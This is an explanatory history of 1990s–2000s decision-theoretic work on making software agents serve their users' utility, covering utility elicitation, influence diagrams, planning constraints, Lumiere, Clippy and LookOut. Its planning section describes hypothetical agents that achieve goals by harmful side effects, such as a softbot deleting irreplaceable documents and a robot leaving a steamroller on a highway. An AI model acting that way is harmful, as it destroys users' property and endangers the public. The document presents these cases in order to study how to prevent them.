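# Making software agents serve their users' utility: decision-analytic work on value alignment, 1990s to early 2000s

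## Agents, users and utility functions in the 1990s

Value alignment is the problem of building an autonomous program or robot that makes the choices its user would want. Between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, a few researchers approached it through decision analysis, which models a decision in terms of its options, its uncertainties and the decision-maker's preferences. They represented the user's preferences as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and asked how to get a program to choose well according to it. Some built office assistants that offered help or moved meetings. Others built simulated drivers, or proved under what conditions a program that pursues its own objective will also do what is best for its user. Hardly any used the phrase "value alignment", which came into wide use only after 2014.

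### Software agents and embedded agents

By the mid-1990s, "agent" was a fashionable word with no settled meaning. In 1996, Jennings and Wooldridge called software agents probably the fastest growing area of information technology, but admitted that nobody agreed on what an agent was. One definition they quoted was "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser compared the competing definitions and considered persistence an important addition, but doubted that an agent needs a special purpose. A broad definition is enough for value alignment. An agent is a program or robot that senses its surroundings and chooses actions without step-by-step instruction, and its user is the person whose interests it is meant to serve.

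The narrower term "embedded agent" came from robotics. Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1990), in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, applied it to computer systems that continuously monitor their changing environments and act on them. They modelled the world as two interacting automata, one for the physical environment and one for the agent, each changing state in response to signals from the other. This let them define exactly what it means for a machine to have information. A variable in the machine carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every state of the world in which the variable has its present value. For example, if a robot's contact switch closes only when the robot is touching a wall, a closed switch carries the information that the robot is touching a wall.

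Kaelbling and Rosenschein also defined goals in terms of the information a variable carries. A variable has the goal *p* if it carries the information that *p* would imply one fixed top-level goal, which they named Nirvana. The designer supplies Nirvana. They described a static goal, a statement that the agent's behaviour is simply designed to make true, as "nothing more than a specification", and considered it somewhat superfluous to attribute such a goal to the agent. So nothing in the agent's machinery checks whether the specification is what the user wanted. The goals in their programming language, Gapps, were also all-or-nothing (perform this action, bring this condition about, keep that condition true). A designer who wants lateness to count as bad and a collision as far worse needs a measure that allows degrees.

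In *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives*, Schoppers and Shapiro (1998) aimed to improve an agent according to a measure stated in its users' terms. The agent did not need to be able to perceive that measure.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses "embedded" in a later, different sense, for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same stuff, can reason about and modify itself, and has no clean input and output channels. Demski and Garrabrant contrast it with a person playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself as an object in it. They call agents of this second kind "dualistic". The embedded agent of 1990, an automaton exchanging signals with another automaton, also looks dualistic by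 that standard. It was "embedded" because it was continuously coupled to a changing environment, and the puzzles about self-reference that occupy the later work hardly arise for it.

### Utility and the standard gamble

The idea that a choice should maximise expected value is old. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring value by an internal quantity he called utility instead of by money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory a set of axioms in 1944. In the 1960s Ronald Howard, Howard Raiffa and others developed it into the practice of decision analysis, which consultants then applied to business, government and medicine.

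Some early AI programs for diagnosis used decision theory in the 1960s, but many AI researchers lost interest in it during the 1970s. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) attribute this partly to a belief that decision theory was hopelessly intractable and too limited to express the structure of human knowledge. They wrote the article to bring AI readers back to decision theory, and its account of utility is close to the one the agent builders adopted. In it, a person whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the best choice under uncertainty is always the one with the highest expected utility. To calculate a choice's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results.

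Analysts measure utilities by asking about gambles. Suppose a woman has an interview in another city. The best outcome for her is to arrive on time on a cheap connecting flight, the second best is to arrive on time on an expensive direct flight, and the worst is to miss the interview. The analyst assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then uses a *standard gamble* to find the utility of the direct flight. The analyst asks her to choose between the direct flight for certain and a lottery that gives her the best outcome with probability 0.95 and the worst with probability 0.05. She chooses the lottery. If the probability of the best outcome is only 0.5, she chooses the direct flight. The analyst adjusts the probability until the woman finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 0.8, the utility of the direct flight is 0.8.

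The connecting flight gets her there on time unless there is fog, and the forecast puts the chance of fog at 30%, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The direct flight runs in any weather and has a utility of 0.8, so she should pay for it. If the chance of fog fell to 10%, the connecting flight's expected utility would rise to 0.9 and she should take it instead.

The consistency conditions justify multiplying and adding in this way. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman 1991) uses axioms called continuity, substitutability, decomposability and monotonicity, and the example shows what each one does.

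- Continuity guarantees that the woman's point of indifference, here 0.8, exists.
- Substitutability allows the analyst to replace the direct flight, wherever it occurs, with the lottery she finds equally good.
- Decomposability allows a lottery whose prizes are lotteries to collapse into a single one. If the direct flight had a 5% chance of cancellation, it would be worth a 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 chance of the best outcome.
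- Monotonicity requires her, between two lotteries with the same two prizes, to prefer the one with the better chance of the better prize.

Together, the axioms imply that every option is equivalent to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the option's expected utility, so anyone who accepts the axioms must also accept the rule of choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

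Doubling all the utilities, or adding 10 to each, would leave every choice unchanged, so 0.8 is not an amount of happiness and cannot be used to compare this traveller with another. The utilities do reflect her attitude to risk. In an example that Henrion and colleagues use, a risk-averse person prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, although the two are worth the same in expected dollars. If $0 has utility 0 and $1,000 has utility 1, this person's utility for $500 must be above 0.5.

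Real outcomes usually differ in several respects. For a patient considering heart surgery, these might be length of life, quality of life, pain and cost. In the multiattribute utility theory that Ralph Keeney and Raiffa published in 1976, the analyst assesses a scale for each attribute and then combines the scales. If the attributes do not interact, a weighted sum is enough: *U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + …, where the weights *k* express how much of one attribute the person would give up for another. If they do interact, the formula needs more terms and the analyst has to ask more questions.

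Decision analysts knew that people do not consistently choose this way. The theory is normative, meaning that it sets out how a person's choices should fit together, and psychologists had documented systematic departures from it. Henrion and colleagues reply that the aim is to improve human reasoning, not to replicate it, and that protocols for assessing utilities elicit the same judgement in several ways as a cross-check. This is a good reply when an analyst is sitting with a client. Henrion and colleagues regard insight, more than the recommended decision, as the main product of an analysis, and a client who finds the recommendation absurd can revise the model. If an agent acts on the model, the client loses that chance to revise it first. Henrion and colleagues expressly excluded autonomous agents from their article.

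### Influence diagrams

A program that uses utilities needs a way to represent a whole decision problem. Howard and James Matheson introduced one, the influence diagram, in 1981. *Influence Diagrams*, reprinted as Howard and Matheson (2005), presents it as a formal description that computers can process and people with little technical training can read. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (Shachter, 2013), a conference paper that dates from 1999, explains that ovals stand for uncertainties, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for values. An arrow into an oval or a diamond shows what its probabilities or its utility depend on, while an arrow into a rectangle shows what the decision-maker will know before deciding.

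The traveller's problem needs three nodes. *Fog* is an oval, with a probability of 0.3 attached. *Flight* is a rectangle with two options. Arrows run from both into a diamond, *Value*, which holds a utility for every combination:

| Flight | Fog | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | No | 1 |
| Connecting | Yes | 0 |
| Direct | No | 0.8 |
| Direct | Yes | 0.8 |

Solving the diagram means finding the option with the highest expected utility, which is again the direct flight at 0.8. Adding an arrow from *Fog* to *Flight* means that she learns about the fog before she books. She can then take the connecting flight on clear days and the direct one on foggy days, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. The gain of 0.14 is the value of the information to her on the utility scale, which analysts convert into money by inverting the utility function. The gain can never be negative,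 since she is free to ignore what she learns. This calculation gives an agent a principled way to decide whether to ask the user something before acting.

Shachter defines an influence diagram as the beliefs and preferences of a single decision-maker. In a program that serves someone else, these come from different people. Heckerman's system Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, took its probabilities from an expert. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 100 findings. Heckerman cut the number of probabilities the expert had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000 by grouping diseases for which a finding was about equally likely. This was decent evidence that decision theory could handle a large practical problem, at least for probabilities. Utilities raise a further difficulty, because an expert's judgment can replace the user's about how often a disease causes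 a symptom but not about how much the user minds pain.

### Markov decision processes

Booking a flight is a single choice, but an agent that runs all day, such as a robot that carries post around an office, makes a long series of choices, each affecting the next. The usual model for such a series is the Markov decision process, on which Howard published a book in 1960.

- The *states* are the situations it can be in: its battery is charged, its battery is low, or it is stranded.
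- The *actions* are to deliver or to recharge.
- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. If the robot delivers while charged, it stays charged with probability 0.8 and ends up low with probability 0.2. If it delivers while low, it stays low or gets stranded, with probability 0.5 each. Recharging always leaves it charged, and a stranded robot stays stranded.
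- The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step: 1 for a step spent delivering, 0 otherwise.
- A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the chances depend only on the present state and action, however the robot got there. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step so that the total stays finite. The total expected from state *s* under policy π is the value function, and it satisfies

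*V*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, π(*s*)) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *V*(*s*′),

that is, the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the robot ends up next, averaged over the possibilities. With γ = 0.9, a policy of delivering when charged and recharging when low is worth about 8.5 from the charged state. A policy of always delivering is worth about 4.7, because sooner or later it strands the robot.

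The model assumes that the agent can always identify its current state, an assumption that designers of real robots often had to drop. It also doesn't represent the user. The reward is the agent's, and it may omit things the person in the office cares about, such as quiet corridors or urgent letters arriving first. Her preferences about those things don't affect the robot's policy. Someone has to design the reward to represent her utility.

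### Principals and agents

Economists study a delegation problem with a similar structure. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as an employee, who has his own interests and whose conduct she can only partly observe. She offers him a contract that ties his pay to what she can observe. The contract must make the job more attractive to him than his next best alternative, and it must make the action she wants the best one for him.

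In software, the conflict of interests disappears. Russell notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the problem resembles the economists' principal-agent problem, but differs because a robot has no interests of its own and people build it to benefit somebody else. The designer writes the program's objective directly instead of paying the program to adopt it. Neither condition on the contract matters, since a program has no other job to go to and no dislike of effort.

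The economist's principal typically knows what she wants and has to motivate someone to do it. An agent's designer can build in the motivation, but still has to learn the wants of a user who may be a stranger, and then express them in quantities the agent can measure. A poorly chosen measure can cause trouble in both settings. A shop that pays its staff per sale may find them selling people things they do not need, and a robot rewarded for each delivery can fail in the same way.

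The word "agent" can mislead in this comparison, because in economics it means someone who acts for another, while in AI, as Russell points out, it has no such connotation. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a principal-agent problem in their account of embedded agency, but theirs concerns a successor much more intelligent than whoever built it. The programs of the 1990s did not surpass their builders in this way, and researchers rarely had to consider an agent that might outwit its user.

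Concern about giving machines the wrong objective predates all of this work. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In his most everyday example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

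Wiener offered no method for getting the purpose right. Decision analysis at least provided a way to write down the user's preferences, and Markov models provided a way to compute what an agent with a given objective will do. That left the questions of how to make the agent's objective serve the user's preferences and how to tell whether it did.

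## Planning programs: from goals to preferences and prohibitions

In the early 1990s, the user of an AI planning program could usually express her preferences only as a goal. A classical planner takes a description of the current world, a goal, and a list of the available actions and their effects. It then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Designers usually assumed that the planner had a complete description of the starting state, that every action had a predictable effect, and that only the planner's actions changed the world.

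Goals make the search for a plan manageable. If the goal is to free disk space, the planner can work backwards, looking first for actions that free disk space and then for whatever those actions require. But any plan that achieves the goal counts as a success, whatever else it does. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed 67 papers on planning algorithms from conferences in 1992, 1994 and 1996, and found that 55 defined success this way.

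### Two kinds of prohibition

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, describe a software robot, or "softbot", whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX documents without backing them up to tape. In their other example, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Both plans achieve their goals, so both are correct by the standard of classical planning.

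The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over the law that it must obey orders. Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of "harm" that a planner could handle, and they added two kinds of condition to the goal. The stronger one, *dont-disturb*, covers things the agent must never make false. For the disk they wrote:

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file) )

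The symbol ∨ means "or", and the condition applies to every *f*, so each file must either be on tape or still exist. A plan satisfies the constraint if every instance of the condition that is true at the start is still true after each action.

A dont-disturb constraint forbids only new damage. If a user wants all her files protected from other readers, and one of them is already readable when the agent starts, the agent need not fix it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no collection of them can be contradictory. Weld and Etzioni point out that no general procedure can check whether a collection of ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold over some period, is consistent.

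The planner applies a test each time it considers adding an action. It compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when, if ever, the effect would break it. Deleting *paper.tex* means that *paper.tex* no longer exists, which breaks the constraint if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

- *Disavow.* If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This fails here because *paper.tex* exists at the start.
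- *Confront.* If the action has the harmful effect only under some condition, the planner adds the subgoal of making that condition false first. This fails too, since deletion removes the file unconditionally.
- *Evade.* The planner arranges for the constraint to hold after the action by some other route. Here it can copy the file to tape before deleting it.
- *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

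If the only way to free the space is to delete valuable files, Weld and Etzioni want the agent to turn the request down.

The weaker condition, *restore*, has to hold only at the end of the plan. With restore(compressed(*f*)), the agent may uncompress old mail files to search them as long as it compresses them again afterwards. The user's request takes priority over restore constraints, so the agent leaves a file uncompressed if that is the only way to do what she asks. The planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness. It then goes through the plan's actions, adds a clean-up goal for each thing they leave out of place, and abandons any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. Since cleaning can also make a mess, as when crumbs from a countertop fall on a clean floor, the planner tests the clean-up actions as well.

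The test takes little computation, and its running time grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the length of the constraint. The number of plans the planner must examine is harder to predict. Refusing actions narrows the search, but it can also push the planner into a much deeper search, or one that never ends. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that the clean-up procedure also has a gap. If two actions would each achieve the goal but one leaves a mess that nothing can clear up, the planner may pick that one in the first phase and never reconsider. Letting it reconsider could mean searching through every way of achieving the goal. They report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are reversible. That is a fair answer for compressed files, but it would not help much with an agent that sends email.

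Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, but objected mainly on computational grounds. A planner with constraints can stop at the first acceptable plan, whereas one that has to find the best plan may, in the worst case, have to examine them all. They accepted that constraints express less than utilities do. For example, an agent making an omelette has to break some eggs, and the difficulty is deciding how many. A constraint to use as few as possible would again require a search through every plan. They left open whether an agent could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods.

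Weld and Etzioni were also doubtful about extending the constraints to harm that the user does to herself. An agent that enforced tidiness on other people would have no representation of what those people were trying to do, and might start clearing up while someone was still working. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying".

### Goals as preferences

Three years earlier, Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, had worked out what a goal implies about preferences. They reject the simplest reading, that every outcome in which the goal is true is better than every outcome in which it is false. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are, and whether it slipped on a peel, and many are worse than some outcomes without bananas.

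Their own definition adds the condition "other things being equal". If *g* is the goal and *x* stands for everything else about the outcome, then *g* is a goal when

(*g*, *x*) ≽ (not *g*, *x*) for every *x*,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". The comparison leaves out any *x* that is possible only with *g* or only without it.

Applied to the softbot, the definition implies that the user prefers a disk at 89% to one at 91% if her documents are intact in both cases. It does not rank a disk at 89% without the documents against a disk at 91% with them, which is the comparison that matters. A classical planner in effect ranks the 89% disk higher by treating the documents as worthless.

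Even several goals give only a partial ranking of outcomes. Wellman and Doyle prove that goals alone rank one outcome above another only if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and is otherwise the same. To compare plans that satisfy different goals, or the same goals with different side effects, someone must also specify how strongly the user prefers each goal and how the goals interact. Achieving a goal may not even raise expected utility, because it can have unwanted side effects.

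Splitting a goal into parts can also go wrong. A planner given the goal "*p* and *q*" normally pursues *p* and *q* as separate subgoals, but Wellman and Doyle show that neither has to be a goal in its own right. For instance, someone may want to sell one house and buy another, but not want to do either alone. A planner that achieves only one could leave her homeless or with two mortgages.

Whether something counts as a goal can also depend on how the designer describes the world. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a person who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes wearing one otherwise. If the description has separate entries for "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain", neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because the preference depends on the weather. Suppose the designer replaces the rain entry with two others, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain"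 and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". Wearing a raincoat then becomes a goal, even though the person's preferences are the same, because the first entry can change while the new ones stay fixed only if the person is out in the rain. The designer can fix this by stating the goal in more fundamental terms, such as "I am dry", or by making it conditional on rain, but both remedies require understanding why the user wants to wear the coat.

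Wellman and Doyle wanted planners to keep using goals, which they regarded as useful approximations to preferences because goals focus the search and make it easy to tell when to stop. In a later paper, *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Wellman and Doyle, 1992), they called for representations of objectives that have a well-defined meaning in terms of utility and can still be built from parts.

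### Partial success and deadlines

Haddawy and Hanks built a representation of this kind by extending the goal. They first dealt with deadlines, in *Representations for Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1992), and gave a fuller account in 1998. They started with a planner that is uncertain about the effects of its actions and so looks for the plan most likely to achieve the goal. Choosing plans this way maximises expected utility only if the utility function has two values, a high one for every outcome in which the goal is true at the end and a low one for all others.

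Suppose the goal is to deliver ten boxes. Plan A delivers all ten with probability 0.6 and otherwise delivers none. Plan B always delivers nine. A planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal chooses A, because B never reaches it. On average, though, A delivers six boxes and B delivers nine.

The average does not determine which plan is better either. Suppose ten boxes have a utility of 1 and no boxes a utility of 0. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.6, so plan B is better if nine boxes are worth more than 0.6 to the user. If every box is worth the same, nine are worth 0.9 and plan B is better. If the boxes contain the parts of a single machine, nine may be worth only 0.1, and plan A is better. Plan A is a standard gamble, so asking the user which plan she prefers is a way of measuring her utility for nine boxes.

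Haddawy and Hanks give each goal its own utility function, with one part for what the agent achieves and another for when it achieves it. The first part can include partial credit. In one of their examples, the goal is to have block B on a red block. The outcome scores 1 if B is on a red block, 0.7 if it is on a block of another colour, and 0 if it is not on a block.

The part for timing is a set of weights. In their main example a truck has to deliver four tons of tomatoes within 240 minutes, and after 280 minutes a delivery is worth nothing. Each minute in between has a weight, and the weights fall in a straight line from 40/820 to 1/820. The utility of the deliveries is

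*U* = Σ *k*ᵢ *u*(*a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the number of tons that arrive in minute *i*, *k*ᵢ is the weight of that minute, and *u*(*a*) = 10*a*. A ton that arrives on time adds about 0.49, and a ton that arrives in the last minute adds about 0.01. A planner with this function can choose between a late plan and an incomplete one, which a planner with the bare goal "four tons by minute 240" can't do.

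The overall utility combines the goals with a term for resources such as fuel. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum, as in Keeney and Raiffa's multiattribute theory. Even the more general formula requires the goals and resources to be *utility independent*, so the user's attitude to gambles over fuel, for example, must not depend on how many tomatoes arrive. If a truck is useful only when it is both fuelled and loaded, fuelling and loading are not utility independent, and the designer has to make them parts of a single goal. A muddy road that makes it hard to have the truck both clean and at the depot does not violate utility independence, because it affects how likely the agent is to achieve both goals, and the user can still value each one separately.

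Two working planners tested Weld and Etzioni's worry about having to examine every plan. PYRRHUS, by Williamson and Hanks, calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of an unfinished plan and discards it if even the upper bound is worse than the best plan found so far. On 13 cargo-delivery problems, search rules the researchers had written for ordinary goals helped PYRRHUS, generally more than they helped a planner with ordinary goals. The rules quickly led it to a decent plan that it could use to reject others. Finding the best plan was easier than the ordinary problem when the deadline was too early for any plan to meet, and harder when it was late enough for any reasonable plan to meet.

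PYRRHUS assumes that the effects of actions are certain. DRIPS, a planner that Haddawy developed with other colleagues, handles uncertainty by comparing whole classes of plans before filling in the details. In a version of the tomato problem with 41 possible plans, it calculated the expected utility of only 12. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it eliminated 89% without evaluating them individually. But DRIPS searches only among plans that fit an outline the designer has supplied. Haddawy and Hanks call the evidence from both systems preliminary, but it suggests that the worst case is not the usual one, at least when the utility function has a convenient structure.

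### Prohibitions or utilities

A prohibition is much easier to state, because a user who wants her files kept can say so in one line without comparing the loss of a file with anything else. But the agent then cannot make that comparison either. A dont-disturb constraint protects a forgotten draft as firmly as a doctoral thesis, and the agent would not delete the draft even if the full disk were about to block all the user's incoming mail.

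With a utility function, the answer depends on the stakes. Suppose that freeing the disk raises the user's utility by 5 units and that losing a file she later needs lowers it by 100. Deleting a file is then worthwhile if the chance that she will need it is below 5%. The agent needs a source for all three numbers, and a mistake in any of them could lead it to delete a file she needs.

A large penalty is not equivalent to a prohibition. If the penalty for losing a thesis is a million units, the agent will still risk losing it for a small gain when the probability is low enough. This follows from the continuity axiom, which requires that some probability of the worst outcome be small enough to accept. An absolute prohibition violates that axiom. For most everyday purposes the axiom seems right to cautious designers and users, who accept some risk to other people's lives when they drive to the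 shops.

Uncertainty makes absolute prohibitions hard to apply. Weld and Etzioni's definitions assume the planner knows what each action will do. If every action has a small chance of destroying a file, a strict prohibition rules out all of them. The designer can set a threshold for acceptable risk, but choosing it means weighing the risk of losing the file against the benefits of acting. Pynadath and Tambe later replied to Weld and Etzioni with office agents that had to act under uncertainty.

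Prohibitions can also conflict when they require an agent to do more than leave things as they are. In *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002), a human supervisor sets policies that limit what agents may do. When policies conflict, the system uses a preference relation over the agent's possible plans, so some ranking of outcomes or plans is still needed.

Utilities need a lot of assessment. Haddawy and Hanks's model requires two functions for each goal, at least one more for resources, and a weight for each goal and for the resources. To find the first of the tomato weights, the analyst asks the user to compare a tenth of a ton in the first minute and nothing afterwards with a lottery. With probability *p*, the lottery gives her a tenth of a ton in each of the forty minutes, and otherwise it gives her no tomatoes. The user in the example is indifferent when *p* is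 2/41. A warehouse manager is unlikely to give that answer with any confidence, and later work on preference elicitation tried to use fewer and easier questions.

Both methods protect only what someone thought to mention. If the constraints don't cover a type of file, the agent may delete files of that type, and if the utility function leaves out spilled tar, the tar has a weight of zero. Weld and Etzioni knew that users might have different notions of harm. One drawback they saw in building safety into an agent's reflexes was that someone would have to re-engineer the agent for each user. Constraints and utility functions are at least separate from the rest of the program, so a new user can replace them.

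Haddawy and Hanks treat the agent's preferences and the decision-maker's preferences as the same thing, and refer sometimes to one and sometimes to the other. This does no harm in their examples, because the tons delivered, the minutes late and the fuel used are all quantities in the planner's model. Treating the two as the same would not work for an agent whose user cares about something the agent cannot measure.

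## Lumiere and LookOut: assistants that weigh whether to act

A planner gets its goal from its user, but an assistant built into an office program often has to guess the goal, because someone struggling with a spreadsheet seldom tells the software what she is trying to do. She may also prefer to work it out alone. From 1993, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research treated whether to offer help as a decision under uncertainty. Their programs estimated the probability that the user wanted help, and the researchers looked for ways to weigh the benefit of helping against the disruption of interrupting her unnecessarily.

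### Inferring what the user needs

In *The Lumiere Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) set out to infer a user's needs from her background, actions and queries. They represent the overall problem as an influence diagram in which the program chooses assistance to maximise the user's expected utility. They distinguish her goals, the tasks she is attending to, from her needs, the information or automated actions that would save her time or effort. The program can observe neither directly, only her mouse movements, her menu choices, the state of the spreadsheet and any question she types.

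To find out which observations were informative, the researchers ran "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. People with varying experience of Microsoft Excel worked through tasks, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them. In another room, experts who did not know the tasks watched a copy of the screen and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor beside the user.

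The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice was harmful because users took it seriously even when it was wrong and began trying out the features it mentioned. The expert then saw the user doing what the advice suggested, concluded that the original guess had been right, and gave more advice in the same direction. With practice the experts offered less advice, broke it into small steps, and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Horvitz and colleagues do not say how many people took part, so the studies show that experts can make this mistake but not how often they do. A program could make the same mistake if it judged its guesses by whether users followed its advice.

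The studies produced a list of clues. A user who opens one menu after another is probably searching for something. One who stops suddenly after a burst of activity may be thinking. Undoing a command, or closing a dialog box without using it, suggests that the last action had an unwanted effect. A long sequence of commands where a shortcut exists suggests that the user does not know it.

The researchers combined these clues in a Bayesian network, which is an influence diagram that contains only the uncertainties. Suppose that 10% of users at a given moment would welcome help, and that these users pause with probability 0.6, while the others pause with probability 0.2. Before a user pauses, the odds that she wants help are 1 to 9. A pause is three times as likely if she wants help, so it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. If she has also been searching through several menus,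 which is five times as likely if she wants help, the odds rise to 15 to 9, a probability of about 0.63.

This calculation assumes that pausing and searching are independent once we know whether she wants help. The network can also include other causes of the same behaviour, such as a distraction unrelated to the spreadsheet, which would make a pause weaker evidence that she wants help. Clues also become less informative over time. For some of them, experts estimated how long the evidence keeps its full weight and how quickly it fades afterwards, with a "half-life" measured in user actions.

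Because Excel did not report most of this, the researchers needed a special version of it, built with the Excel team's help, and a small language for turning streams of clicks and keystrokes into events with names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The finished prototype reasoned about some 40 problems a user might have with Excel and recognised about 600 terms in typed questions. It calculated the probability of each need and, separately, the probability that the user would like help at that moment.

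The prototype offered help unasked when the second probability passed a threshold the user had set. *Lumiere Project*, an overview on Horvitz's website, describes a "volume control" that appeared with every offer and let her ask for more or fewer interruptions. The offer came in a small window that did not take over the keyboard and disappeared with a brief apology if she ignored it.

The working prototype did less than the influence diagram described. It used probabilities throughout, but left users to weigh costs and benefits themselves when they set the threshold with a slider. Horvitz and colleagues experimented with setting the threshold by a cost-benefit analysis based on the user's preferences about interruptions, but they reported no results. They also published no comparison of people working with and without Lumiere.

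### What Microsoft shipped in Office 97

In January 1997, Microsoft released the Office Assistant, an animated character that sat in a corner of the screen and answered questions about the software. The default character was a paper clip, which the public came to call Clippy. According to Technologizer's *Bob and Beyond* (2010), Horvitz's prototype helped motivate the Office group to build the assistant, which used code from Microsoft Bob, an unsuccessful software package for home users that featured cartoon guides.

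Horvitz and colleagues list what changed on the way from the prototype to the product:

| | Lumiere prototype | Office 97 Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each Office program |
| User's expertise | A stored profile, updated as she works | Not considered |
| Actions | Combinations of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from her actions | Analysed on their own |
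| Unrequested help | Offered when the probability that she wants it passes her threshold | Not governed by probability or expected utility |

The Bayesian part worked only when the user called for it. Steven Sinofsky, who had led the Office 97 design team, gave an example in a later Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*. If someone chose Print, cancelled, chose Print again and then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing.

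Horvitz writes that the character's uninvited tips came from a different mechanism, "a relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team put on top of the Bayesian one. When he and his colleagues heard the plan, they worried that it would distract people. Salon's *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), published a few months after the release, describes the optional periodic tips as "essentially randomly generated".

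Users in online discussion groups called the Assistant pesky, rude and "abysmally cheerful". Sinofsky told Salon that such comments were unrepresentative and that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive. Microsoft (2001) nevertheless announced that the character would be off by default in the next version of Office.

In "042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown," a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky later wrote that deciding when to step in was the hardest part of the design, and that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. He was hurt when the researcher behind the Bayesian technology told *The Economist* that the trouble came from using too little of that technology. But the mistake he singles out is a rule that applied when someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a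 name, and pressed return. The Assistant then displayed a message saying that the user seemed to be writing a letter, and if the user accepted its help, it launched a complicated series of forms.

Horvitz and Sinofsky each had a reputation at stake, but their accounts agree more than their tone suggests. Typing "Dear" and a name is strong evidence that a user is writing a letter, but poor evidence that she wants help with it. Lumiere estimated the two probabilities separately, and a program that did so could have been nearly certain she was writing a letter and still not interrupt. The shipped Assistant did not use decision theory to decide when to interrupt, so its interruptions are weak evidence against decision theory. They are also no evidence that Lumiere would have done better. Lumiere had been tested on a far smaller set of problems, and Sinofsky may be right that its method could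 not yet handle all of Office.

### LookOut and the threshold for acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described LookOut, a program for a much narrower task that decided whether to intervene by explicitly calculating expected utility. LookOut worked alongside Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask her, or go ahead without asking.

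If LookOut goes ahead, it searches the message for a date and time, opens the calendar and fills in an appointment for the user to correct and save. If a message written yesterday says "tomorrow", LookOut interprets that as today. If it can't find an exact time, it shows the most relevant day, week or month and leaves the rest to the user. Horvitz recommends falling back this way in general, "doing less" but getting it right.

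The probability comes from a support vector machine, a statistical method that learns from examples to sort items into two classes. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

To get from a probability to a decision, LookOut needs a utility for each of four outcomes. Suppose they are:

| | She wants the calendar | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1 | 0.2 |
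| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that she wants the calendar, acting has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2, and doing nothing has *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 1. In general, acting is better when

*p* [*u*(act, goal) − *u*(no act, goal)] > (1 − *p*) [*u*(no act, no goal) − *u*(act, no goal)].

The first bracket is the benefit *B* of acting when she wants it, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The second is the harm *H* of acting when she does not, here 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Rearranging gives the threshold:

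*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57.

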